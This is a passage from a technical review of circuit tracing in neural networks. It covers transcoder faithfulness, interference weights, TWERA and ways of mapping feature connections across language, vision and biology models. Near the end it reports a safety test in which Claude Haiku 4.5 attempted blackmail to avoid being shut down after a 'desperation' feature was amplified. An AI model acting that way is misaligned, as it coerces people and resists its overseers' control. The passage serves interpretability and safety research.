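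The default settings typically remove 90 per cent of the nodes and about 99.8 per cent of the links. For "IASG", another invented acronym, the default settings left 55 nodes, while a looser threshold of 95 per cent left 236. The graphs in figures are even smaller, because researchers select the part they find interesting. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the model's behaviour these selections explain, because the selections omit necessary but uninteresting features, such as one for "this is a math problem".

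### How well the graphs predict interventions

Error nodes have no inputs, so a path that reaches one can't be traced further back. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much this limits tracing. Completeness is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features and tokens rather than errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to prompt tokens.

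If a fifth of every node's input came from errors, completeness would be 0.8 for any graph, but the replacement score would be 0.8² = 0.64 if the output were two steps from the tokens and 0.8⁴ = 0.41 if it were four. Shorter paths therefore raise the replacement score even if each step is no more accurate, which probably explains much of the advantage of cross-layer transcoders. For a prompt that the model completes with "telephone", the replacement score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer ones, while completeness was similar, at 0.80 and 0.78 respectively. In an example about capital cities, the average path had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Cross-layer transcoders also did better on average over a larger set of prompts. Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 for their own transcoders, but on other models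 and prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the original model takes the steps in the graph, which neither score shows. They removed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the change in later features. The rank correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72.

That result is encouraging, but part of it follows from the experiment's design. Removing a feature subtracts its decoder directions from the stream. The target's input is computed from the stream with the same fixed weights that determined the link's value, and the experiment also holds attention fixed. Direct effects therefore agree almost automatically, as Ameisen and colleagues point out. The test is more informative about effects that pass through intermediate features. The comparison also ignores sign, so it doesn't show whether the graph correctly separates excitation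 from inhibition.

In a broader test, researchers changed activations in the same way in the local replacement model and the original model, then compared all the resulting changes downstream. One layer later, the two sets of changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but their squared difference was about 40 per cent of the size of the effect. The differences grew considerably over further layers. Single links in a prompt graph are therefore more reliable than long chains, and the direction of an effect is more reliable than its size.

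Some interventions on whole groups of features had very specific effects. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of paths in the graph handles the last digits and another handles the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The first digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. But reversing the features for a final 9 gave 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92, because 6 + 6 = 12. The experiment supports the separation into two sets of paths more strongly than it supports any exact account of the arithmetic.

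Researchers can also test the method on a mechanism already worked out by other means. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied it to GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model, using a cross-layer transcoder with 59 per cent token accuracy. GPT-2 Small completes prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found MLP neurons that promote years later than the starting year and suppress earlier ones, whatever the starting year is.

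The transcoder's features were relevant but divided the task differently. The most influential feature for the answer "18" promotes large numbers, especially those above 60, with no clear dependence on the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Another feature contributes only when the starting year is between 6 and 14, and promotes years from about 10 to 30. Many such narrow features could together produce the right answers. Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt and scored each one in isolation, so it may have missed more general ones. Still, someone reading only that graph would probably not have found the known mechanism.

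### Steps that the transcoder skips

When the magnitude of the residual stream grows with depth, a model has to keep amplifying a feature to keep it readable. Cross-layer transcoders are meant to merge these repeated features, including in cases of cross-layer superposition. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed to features in layer 1. Collapsing the path removes clutter and the risk that one missing feature breaks the chain.

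But the chain may have involved more than repetition. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. None of this appears in the cross-layer graph. Ameisen and colleagues concede that if the original model works this way, their cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful here.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a network whose steps are known. Its researchers set the weights of two MLP layers by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its inputs is true. Inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false. The first layer computes

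e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

With a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1, the first layer gives e = h = 1 and f = g = 0. The second layer gives i = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the expression is true.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly for all 16 possible inputs, but it never activated a feature in the second layer. It had learned a lookup table of eight features in the first. Four of them recognise the four inputs that make the expression true, and the other four each detect a way for one XOR to be false. A simplified version of the feature for our input is

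T = ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3)

T equals 1 for this input and 0 for the other 15. It writes 1 to e and h in the first layer's output and to i in the second's. The prompt graph would therefore have links from the inputs to T and from T to i, but none from e or h to i.

Hiding e and h from the second layer shows how the replacement model differs from the real network. In the real network, i falls to ReLU(−1) = 0, but in the replacement model it stays at 1 because T writes it directly. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network did learn a second-layer feature that reads e, f, g and h.

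The sparsity penalty is lower for the shortcut. A faithful transcoder could use one feature that writes e and h, with a decoder norm of √2, and another in the second layer that writes i, with a norm of 1. If c = 1 in the penalty, the total for these two features is tanh √2 + tanh 1 = 1.65 in units of λ. T writes all three with a norm of √3, so its penalty is tanh √3 = 0.94.

The shortcut needs more features in total, because every input that makes the expression true needs its own. An AND of ten XORs would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such inputs. The penalty applies only to active features, so the extra features don't increase it and are a problem only if the transcoder runs out of features. In a large language model, however, many of these lookup tables might be too big to learn, which would make the transcoder more likely to follow the real intermediate steps.

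The evidence from real models is less direct. The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 Small. In the cross-layer version, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer version had similar numbers across layers. They also traced several dozen prompts through Gemma 2 2B using published transcoders. Nearly all the contribution to the output came from features in the first two layers when they used the cross-layer transcoder, but it built up steadily with depth when they used the per-layer transcoders.

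The shortcut would produce both results. But a perfectly faithful cross-layer transcoder would also favour early layers to some extent, because it represents a persistent feature only once, where the feature begins. The counts therefore can't show whether the transcoder merged repeated features or skipped steps.

A more telling case comes from Gemma 2 2B, which has memorised the MIT software licence and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph contains general features that promote present-tense verbs in a list of such verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect in an invented licence that the model could not have memorised. The researchers found no equivalent features in the cross-layer graph, so that graph makes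 the prediction look like pure memorisation. The interventions suggest that the verb features contribute to the model's prediction, but don't establish that the rest of the per-layer graph is right.

### Does a skipped step matter?

One reply is that a wrong circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. The simplified lookup table does make such a prediction. When a = 2, b = −1, c = 1 and d = 1, the network computes e = 2 and i = 1. In the table, T is ReLU(2 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 3) = 0 and the other three features for true inputs are also 0, so i = 0. Training never included a = 2, so it could not rule out this error.

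The toy model paper argues that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. Two programs could multiply every pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication, and an account of one would be false of the other. This seems right if the goal is to learn how the network reaches its answer. If the goal is only to predict behaviour, the relevant tests are unfamiliar inputs and interventions, and a transcoder that passed them all would be good enough.

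Changing the penalty might remove the incentive. One proposal is to add up the decoder norms layer by layer, as Lindsey and colleagues did for crosscoders, instead of taking the norm of all the decoder directions joined into one vector. T's norm would then be √2 + 1 = 2.41. If the penalty were proportional to the norm, T's penalty would equal the total for the two faithful features. With tanh still in place, though, T's penalty would be only tanh 2.41 = 0.98, compared with 1.65 for the two features. This may be why the change made little difference to how active features were spread over layers in an informal trial on Qwen 3, another language model. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. Training would take less compute, but features could still skip steps within their range.

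Per-layer transcoders don't guarantee faithfulness either. In the toy network, the residual stream still carries a, b, c and d when the second layer reads it. A second-layer transcoder could therefore learn the same four lookup features, reproduce i for all 16 inputs, and miss the role of e and h. Training encourages this solution less than it does in a cross-layer transcoder, because the per-layer transcoder needs an active second-layer feature either way. When Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in both kinds of replacement model, the direction of the effects matched the original model about equally well. The per-layer version matched the size of the effects more accurately one layer later, but in the largest versions its errors then grew slightly faster. So when the two kinds of graph disagree, neither can be used to judge the other, and one has to intervene on the original model.

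### Attention, errors and inactive features

Freezing attention makes the links exact, but the graph then can't explain why the model attended to particular tokens, which for some prompts is the main thing to explain. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show why attention went to that word, which is presumably that "Aunt" came before it. In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature on the tokens after "(B)" but didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases. Their interventions also hold attention fixed, so they can't reveal the omission.

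Attention scores can be divided among features, but only in pairs. A head computes the score between two tokens as a product of a vector from the token that looks (the query) and one from the token it looks at (the key). If features i with activations aᵢ and directions dᵢ make up the first stream, and features j the second, then

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ (dᵢ · M dⱼ)

where M combines the head's query and key matrices. In the first example, a large term might pair a feature for "the current word is Aunt" with one for "the previous word was Aunt". With a hundred active features at each token, a single head has 10,000 such terms, and several heads may share one job. Kamath and colleagues (2025) worked on attributing attention in this way, and Draye and colleagues cite them when they name it as an important next step. Their own library still freezes attention.

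Errors can also hide a mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a message with scrambled capitalization and spelling, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace the features behind the refusal back to the request.

The graphs also omit inactive features, though an answer sometimes depends on a feature staying off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known people suppress features that lead the model to decline to answer. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan would not show the suppressed features. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin. The edge formula still applies to a suspected inactive feature, because it describes the feature's value before the threshold. DifFRACT uses this to trace what keeps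 an inactive feature below zero. Choosing which of millions of inactive features to examine remains difficult.

### Vision models and image generators

Three projects in 2026 applied the method beyond text. All used per-layer transcoders, which avoid the particular incentive to skip layers but produce graphs with more repetition.

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines how image models recognise concepts that have no visible form, such as "angry". The study covered CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and DINOv2. It used three sets of icons, each covering 100 abstract concepts and grouped by whether the icons contained the word itself. In CLIP, the paths often ran from colours and shapes through an object such as fire to the abstract concept. For icons that spelled out the word, the paths instead ran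 from strokes to features for text.

They then added noise to the features on the strongest paths. Fairly strong noise on features carrying half of the measured flow reduced the probability of the correct concept by a factor of about seven. The same noise on random features had an effect several orders of magnitude smaller. This is good evidence that the paths matter to CLIP's answer, though it doesn't test each step in them.

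The distribution of flow over layers is harder to interpret. Ding and colleagues start with a flow of 1 at the output and divide it backwards among the positive links into each node. They found most of it in layers 0–1 and 4–5 of CLIP's 12 layers, with a sharp decline after layer 6. But early layers collect flow from every layer above them, so some of the concentration there comes from the measure itself. If every node in a 12-layer network received equal contributions from the input and from each earlier layer, the n-th layer would have a flow of 1/(n + 1), falling from 1/2 in the first layer to 1/13 in the last. This baseline has no second peak like the one at layers 4–5.

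In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) traced Gemma-3-4B-it. This model turns an image into 256 tokens and processes them with text in 34 layers. Features that respond to a concept in both images and text appeared only from about layer 20. The graph for an image of Mars contained a feature for space shuttles, although the image showed none.

For the prompt "This is the planet", Yang and colleagues suppressed the features for Mars and activated those from a matching graph for Earth. Later features and the output changed to match Earth. They judged the results by eye, and they ran the experiments in the model with transcoders in place of its MLP blocks, so the experiment tests whether the graph describes this replacement model and is weaker evidence about the original. They also often saw many near-identical visual features in one graph, and suggest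 that cross-layer transcoders might merge them. The method is also slow. A simple graph took 20 minutes on an H100, but finding out what its roughly 1,000 features respond to took 20 hours.

Image generators remove noise over several steps, which adds another dimension to the trace. Mazur and colleagues studied FLUX.1[schnell], using four steps per image, and gave each transcoder the current step as an extra input. Without it, the transcoders for text had twice the error or needed several times as many active features. Each graph covers one feature at one image position and one step, so it explains only a small part of the image. It still starts with about 10,000 nodes and can take 40 minutes to compute. Summing each feature's contributions over all positions leaves 900 to 1,000 nodes, and pruning reduces these by a further factor of 2.4. However, summing can hide positive and negative contributions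 that cancel.

The graphs showed the prompt's influence giving way to that of the developing image over the four steps, as other work had already found. Ten sets of interventions provide a stronger test, because people compared the images without knowing which had been altered. One set aimed to overcome the model's tendency to give an object its usual colour. Changing features chosen from the graph did this more often than changing the target feature alone by the same total amount. It also destroyed the object less often than changing features that tended to be active together with the target. The colour results held in a related model, FLUX.1[dev], and were in the same direction in SD3.5-medium, though only a vision-language model judged those images.

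## Connections that hold for every input

A prompt graph applies to a single prompt. In an example from Dunefsky and colleagues, an experiment on one input might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. It wouldn't show whether English surnames also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish-surname feature is sometimes active without having this effect. Answering such questions requires knowing how features are connected in general.

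### The fixed part of a link

Suppose s is a transcoder feature at an early layer and t is one at a later layer. If both are at the same token, the direct contribution of s to t is

contribution = a_s × (d_s · e_t)

Here a_s is the activation of s, d_s is the direction s writes, and e_t is the direction t reads. The activation depends on the prompt, but the link's virtual weight, the dot product of d_s and e_t, depends only on the model's weights.

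Let t read the direction (0.6, 0.8). A feature that writes (1, 0) has a virtual weight of 0.6 with t, one that writes (0.8, −0.6) has a weight of 0, and one that writes (0, −1) has a weight of −0.8. If the first feature has an activation of 5 on some prompt, it adds 5 × 0.6 = 3 to the value that t compares with its threshold. On a prompt where the feature is inactive, it adds nothing, but the virtual weight is still 0.6.

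Sparse autoencoder features before and after an MLP block have no such fixed weight between them, because the slope that relates them changes with the input.

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder may write at several layers before t reads the stream, so Ameisen and colleagues add up those directions first:

V_st = ( Σ_{ℓ_s ≤ ℓ < ℓ_t} d_{s,ℓ} ) · e_t

If s writes (1, 0) at layer 5 and (0.5, 1) at layer 6, and t reads (0.6, 0.8), the virtual weight is 0.6 when t is at layer 6. When t is at layer 7, the two directions that s writes add up to (1.5, 1), so the weight is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7.

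This covers only what t reads directly from the residual stream at the same token. Attention heads can also carry what s writes to another token. If W is the fixed matrix that a head applies to what it moves, and α is the attention that the later token pays to the earlier one, the contribution through that head is

a_s × α × (W d_s · e_t)

If W swaps the two coordinates, a feature that writes (1, 0) arrives as (0, 1), and its dot product with (0.6, 0.8) is 0.8. With an activation of 5 and an attention weight of 0.25, it contributes 1. Only the 0.8 is the same for every input, because the activation and the attention weight depend on the prompt. In a model with 12 heads per layer, there are also 13³ = 2,197 such routes across three attention layers, because at each layer the signal can stay in the residual stream or pass through one of the 12 heads.

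Finally, s can affect t through features in between. Each of those has a threshold, so the effect depends on what else is active. ReLUs cause the same problem for expanded weights in image networks. Normalization also varies with the prompt. Two features with a virtual weight of zero can therefore still affect each other through attention or other features.

One can calculate the same kind of weight between a feature and each token in the vocabulary, using the model's initial vector for that token. Dunefsky and colleagues call the resulting list a de-embedding. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Without looking at any text that activates the feature, they concluded from these tokens that it generally responds to Polish surnames. The label is slightly too narrow, since "oglu" is a Turkish ending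 and "chenko" a Ukrainian one.

### Interference

A transcoder feature has a virtual weight with every feature in every later layer, including features that are never active on the same text. Most of these weights are small, but there are many of them. In a stream with 1,000 dimensions, two random directions of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 1/√1,000 = 0.03. Among a million unrelated features, about 1,600 would have a virtual weight above 0.1 or below −0.1 with any given feature. Weights that have no effect on the inputs the network actually receives are called interference.

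Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem using a feature of their 18-layer model that promotes the names of games. Many of the features connected to it by the largest virtual weights were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games. A few made sense, such as another feature for saying a game's name and one for ultimate frisbee.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains why superposition leads to interference. When features share dimensions, the connections between them have to share dimensions too. In the earlier example, three features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. If the network only has to pass each feature on unchanged, then with three dimensions every feature could have a weight of 1 to itself and 0 to the others, but in the plane the weights to the others are −0.5.

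The −0.5 is a real part of the network's computation, but such weights don't help the network do its task. Some researchers suspect that they are one cause of adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. Olah and colleagues compared two small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and differ only in their random seeds. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. This suggests that one can recognise interference by comparing a network with a second one, provided one can identify the same features in both.

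In that experiment, the useful weights were also larger than most of the others, so one could have ignored the small ones. Size is a less reliable guide in real models. Olah and colleagues point to a feature for encoded text in an earlier one-layer language model, where useful and interfering weights overlap in size. They reproduced this overlap by compressing a more complicated set of connections among 128 features into 16 dimensions.

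### Weighting links by what is active together

One way to filter out interference is to check which features are active together on real text. Ameisen and colleagues first consider multiplying each virtual weight by the average activation of the source, counting only tokens where the target is active. Because weak activations often have mixed meanings, they prefer to give more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active:

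TWERA = V_st × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

The name stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution, and E is an average over many tokens of text. The fraction is a co-activation ratio, which is the source's average activation weighted by the target's activation. Suppose the target is active on only two tokens, with activations of 3 and 1, and the source's activations on those tokens are 4 and 0. The ratio is (3 × 4 + 1 × 0) / (3 + 1) = 3.

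| Link | Virtual weight | Co-activation ratio | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large weight, features rarely active together | 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Small weight, features often active together | 0.1 | 6 | 0.6 |

The small weight now ranks 30 times higher than the large one. When the researchers reordered the game feature's connections this way, many more of the top ones were interpretable. The other game feature and the ultimate frisbee feature stayed near the top, and many unrelated features dropped out.

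The second link in the table also illustrates their main reservation. Many extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA scores, so the score doesn't only remove large interference weights but also ranks some tiny weights highly. Suppose two features both respond to text about games but play no part in computing each other. Because they are often active together, even a slight accidental overlap between their directions would look like an important link. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) add that the score depends on the text used to compute it. A feature pair that looks unimportant on news articles might matter on program code.

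TWERA also handles inhibition badly. If a source has a virtual weight of −5 and always switches the target off, the two are never active together, so the ratio and the score are both 0. A ranking by TWERA could therefore easily leave out the links in Claude 3.5 Haiku that keep the model from declining to answer questions about known people. TWERA also leaves out everything that passes through attention.

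### A map of addition

An alternative to reweighting the links is to study only the features that matter for a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues did this for the 10,000 sums a + b with a and b from 0 to 99. They kept the features that were active on at least 10 of these prompts and drew the virtual weights between them. For the 18-layer model, this left 2,931 features, whose connections they published as an interactive map. They describe the clearest patterns in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

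Most links in the restricted map were interpretable. Some features detect one of the numbers, or a property of it such as its last digit. These feed "lookup" features, which respond to a combination, for example one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. The lookup features then feed features for properties of the sum, such as a last digit of 5, and also directly raise the scores of matching answers. Almost no feature represented the complete answer until the last few layers, so the model seems to combine several partial results.

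There is a reason why the model needs an intermediate step. The value that a feature compares with its threshold is a sum of contributions. If each contribution comes from only one of the two numbers, the value for x + y has the form p(x) + q(y), and

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

Suppose a feature adds a contribution from each number and is active when the total exceeds a threshold. If it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because these use the same four contributions. A feature for "the sum is 5" therefore can't be computed directly from features for the separate numbers, and lookup features provide the intermediate step.

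The feature labels in this map are better supported than most labels for text features. A grid with one cell for each of the 10,000 sums shows exactly when a feature is active, so nobody has to guess its meaning from a few examples. But most tasks have too many possible inputs to list. The map also shows only links through the residual stream, not how attention brings the two numbers together at the equals sign.

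### Which virtual weights affect the output

The most direct way to find interference is to remove a weight and measure the effect on the model's predictions. Olah and colleagues distinguish this from a definition that compares each weight with its value in an ideal network, where every feature has its own dimension. If a weight is 1.2 and its ideal value is 1, the extra 0.2 is interference under the second definition, but under the removal test the whole weight is useful if the loss rises without it.

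Both definitions take too much computation to apply to every weight in a large model, since ten million features have 10¹⁴ ordered pairs. Olah and colleagues therefore used their toy networks to test simpler scores, including the size of the weight, how often it has an effect, and a score like TWERA, against the effect of removal. The scores looked more promising when judged by how much of the weights' total benefit they preserved than by how many useful weights they found. This suggests that many of the useful weights the scores missed were unimportant. The researchers ask readers to treat all these results as preliminary and to have low confidence in them.

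*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* applies the removal test to a trained one-layer transformer. The model has 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a transcoder with 4,096 features. Rewriting it as separate connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs gives about 331 million virtual weights. The researchers scored each weight's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the output probabilities. For a sample of weights, they also measured helpfulness, the average rise in loss when they remove the weight.

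A weight that raises the score of one output token has a simple formula for this. If the weight adds c to the token's score, and the token then has a probability p, removing the weight changes the loss by

log(1 − p(1 − e⁻ᶜ)) + c if the token is correct

log(1 − p(1 − e⁻ᶜ)) if it isn't

If c = 2 and p = 0.01, removing the weight lowers the loss by about 0.009 each time the token is incorrect and raises it by about 1.99 each time the token is correct. The weight therefore helps on average if the token is correct more than about once in 230 cases.

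The model had learned to complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the final "E" follows the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the output promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight could only make the predictions worse. Its effectiveness was about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers sorted by effectiveness instead of size, the top two tokens were "T" and "E", both plausible continuations in capital letters.

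Some large weights were helpful, such as the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text, which went to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Effectiveness was a better guide overall, but it didn't completely separate helpful weights from harmful ones. The sampled weights were all helpful only at the very top of the ranking.

One feature in the model, which responds to line breaks in program code, also shows why inhibition matters. Attention supplies similar amounts of input at line breaks and at other kinds of white space, but negative weights from the other white-space tokens keep the feature from responding strongly to them. These negative weights were among the most effective and helpful inputs. TWERA would probably give them low scores because the feature is weak or inactive on those tokens. The effectiveness score avoids this by recalculating the feature's activation as if the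 weight were absent.

Removing the least effective 70 per cent of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (units based on natural logarithms), from 3.38. Removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07 and still left some 50 million weights. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 per cent were helpful on average, though for many of them the researchers couldn't rule out an effect of zero. They estimate that keeping 2.43 per cent of the weights would preserve 90 per cent of the total benefit, ignoring any effects of removing many weights together. That is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times as many as the original model has parameters.

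Interference is only part of what makes a general map hard to read, because even a perfect filter would leave millions of helpful connections in a very small model. The researchers suspect that a better set of features could reduce that number, for example if many tokens with the same role shared one connection.

### Using connections to describe features

Even an incomplete set of links can help to work out what a single feature does. WeightLens, one of two methods in *Circuit Insights*, describes features by the tokens that activate them, without searching a dataset for examples. Golimblevskaia and colleagues start with the first layer and work upwards in three steps:

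1. They calculate the feature's virtual weight with every token and keep those that are unusually large, at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations above the mean, depending on the model.
2. They do the same for features in earlier layers, with a cutoff of 3 standard deviations, and add the tokens that describe those features to the list.
3. They run each candidate token through the model and keep it only if it activates the feature.

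The third step is essential because if an earlier layer has about 16,000 features with normally distributed weights, about 22 of them would pass the cutoff of 3 standard deviations by chance.

In a test of about 250 features per layer, the method produced a validated description for 58.8 per cent of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7 per cent in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B. Many of the others probably depend on context, which a test with single tokens can't detect. In Gemma and Llama, fewer features received a description in the middle layers than in the early ones, and the number partly recovered in later layers.

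A language model then judged the descriptions. The text it wrote from WeightLens descriptions activated the features at least as well as the text it wrote from descriptions based on the most strongly activating examples. But features were more likely to respond to things the WeightLens description didn't mention. All the methods scored poorly on whether a feature changes the output as described, which the researchers attribute partly to redundancy among transcoder features.

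WeightLens mainly looks at what feeds into a feature, whereas an experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) looks at the features that a feature feeds into. When a model was asked for the colour of grass, two features in its middle layers activated, and both seemed to be about green. The examples that activated them most strongly were similar, as were the output tokens they promote directly. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

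Their strongest connections to later features, as measured by TWERA, explained the difference. The first feature connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", and the second to features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages. The researchers then asked the model for the code for green, and inhibiting the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. The test is convincing because they derived the new prompt from the connections before trying it.

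They also collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, inhibiting exactly one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely they were to have this effect. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would score 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
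|---|---|
| Strongest examples | 0.457 |
| Strongest examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Strongest examples and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Later connections helped more than promoted tokens did, but the effect was modest. The improvement from 0.446 to 0.355 would result if the right feature moved up one place in two to four of the ten groups. Anthropic presents the work as informal and gives no uncertainty estimate.

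The same approach helped with a safety test of Claude Haiku 4.5, in which an assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Several features seemed to be about desperation, but only one had connections that suggested it would make the model act on that desperation. Amplifying that feature led the model to attempt blackmail, while amplifying the others did not. This is one scenario, but it shows why a description of what activates a feature may not be enough to predict what the feature does.

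### Estimating links from data

Virtual weights come from the model and its transcoders, and data enters only if someone uses it to filter them. One can also ignore the weights and estimate the links entirely from activations. CircuitLasso, a method by Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, does this with linear regression. If Z₁ and Z₂ contain the feature activations of an earlier and a later layer on the same inputs, it looks for the matrix A that minimises

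‖Z₂ − AᵀZ₁‖² + λ‖A‖₁

The first term measures how badly the earlier features predict the later ones, and the second pushes most coefficients to zero. Each nonzero coefficient becomes a link. The method needs no interventions but assumes links run from earlier to later layers and are approximately linear.

It also relies on the data to separate features that tend to be active together. In the earlier toy network with two inputs, b2 copies a1 and has no connection to a2. If the two inputs are always equal, a1 and a2 predict b2 equally well. Coefficients of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 and 0.5 give the same error and the same penalty, so the regression can't identify the real link.

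Yin and colleagues tested the method on 17 small transformers with known circuits, 16 of them synthetic. They counted the links each method missed or wrongly added. CircuitLasso averaged 3.16 errors and took 16.3 seconds, compared with 2.98 errors and 49.1 seconds for the better of the two methods based on estimated interventions. Four fifths of CircuitLasso's errors were missed links. These tests involved attention heads and MLP outputs, and the results might not carry over to many thousands of sparse features.

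To study such features, the researchers ran GPT-2 Small on 8,551 sentences that linguists had marked as grammatical or not. They traced a feature for words ending in "-self" through five layers, and found other features that merged or dropped meanings along the way. But their map connected a feature for hunger and thirst to the "-self" feature in the last layer. They call this link spurious and suggest that the two often occur in the same sentences. Such errors are likely with this sample because the feature numbers in the map run above 29,000, so each regression had more than three times as many possible inputs as sentences.

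Interventions avoid this confusion because they change the earlier feature directly. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) used them to map almost all of one layer of Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov set each of 4,065 sparse autoencoder features at layer 5 to zero in turn and measured how the features at layers 6, 11 and 17 changed. The computation took 17.7 hours on a laptop.

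He kept a link if the effect was larger than half a standard deviation and had a consistency score above 0.7. This left 1,393,850 links, or 343 per feature on average. Half of them led to layer 6, 32 per cent to layer 11 and 18 per cent to layer 17. Unlike a virtual weight, each link represents a total effect, including whatever passes through attention and other features, so a link from layer 5 to layer 17 doesn't mean that the later feature takes input directly from the earlier one.

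The main weakness is that he tested each feature on only 20 cells, all from one cell line. If the changes in a later feature varied randomly around zero, the effect size (their mean divided by their standard deviation) would still exceed the cutoff about 4 per cent of the time with 20 cells. Each layer has 4,608 features, so there were 4,065 × 3 × 4,608, or about 56 million, possible links, and the map contains 2.5 per cent of them. The consistency rule would remove some chance results, and many later features may not have changed at all, so the links may be real, but their number alone can't establish that. Repeating the procedure with 20 other cells would show how many of the links reappear.

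Kendiukhov compares the map with his earlier map of only 30 features, chosen because they matched known biology. The earlier map averaged 1,737 links per feature, from 200 cells and 12 later layers. He suggests that the new map may have fewer links per feature because its sample was smaller, but the number of layers matters too. The averages per later layer are much closer, at 145 for the earlier map and 114 for the new one.

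He also argues that choosing features with known biological labels misses important ones, since 8 of the 20 most connected features had no label. However, about 46 per cent of all the features had no label, so we would expect about 9 unlabelled features in a random 20. Whether a feature has a label therefore seems unrelated to how connected it is. Selecting by label would still miss many highly connected features, but no larger a proportion of them than of features overall.

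As with single channels in image networks, removing one feature at a time can miss redundancy. Kendiukhov therefore also tested eight groups of three features, on 200 cells each, and compared the effect of removing all three with the sum of their separate effects. The ratio of the combined effect to the sum averaged 0.59 for groups of three and about 0.74 for pairs. He interprets this as redundancy, but he ignored the signs of the separate effects when adding them up, and opposite effects would also lower the ratio. If removing one feature raises a later one by 1 and removing another lowers it by 0.5, removing both might raise it by 0.5, as expected without redundancy, but the ratio would be 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33.

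## Making a whole-network view small enough to read

Kendiukhov's map covers the effects of a single layer and already has almost 1.4 million links, far more than anyone could read. Researchers who want a view of a whole network have to leave most of it out, and they differ in what they keep. They also use "global" to mean several different things.

### Four senses of "global"

A view of a network can be global in four senses:

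- All layers: it covers every depth from input to output.
- All units: every unit or learned feature has a place in it, not only the strongest ones.
- All inputs: what it shows holds for any input, not just for one prompt or a sample of images.
- All behaviours: it isn't limited to one class, task or answer.

The last two are easy to confuse. The map of addition described earlier covers every sum of two numbers below 100, but addition is only one behaviour. Kendiukhov didn't select a behaviour but used only 20 cells as inputs.

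| View | All layers | All units | All inputs | All behaviours | What is left to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of one channel | No | No | No, only what activates it most | No | One channel in detail |
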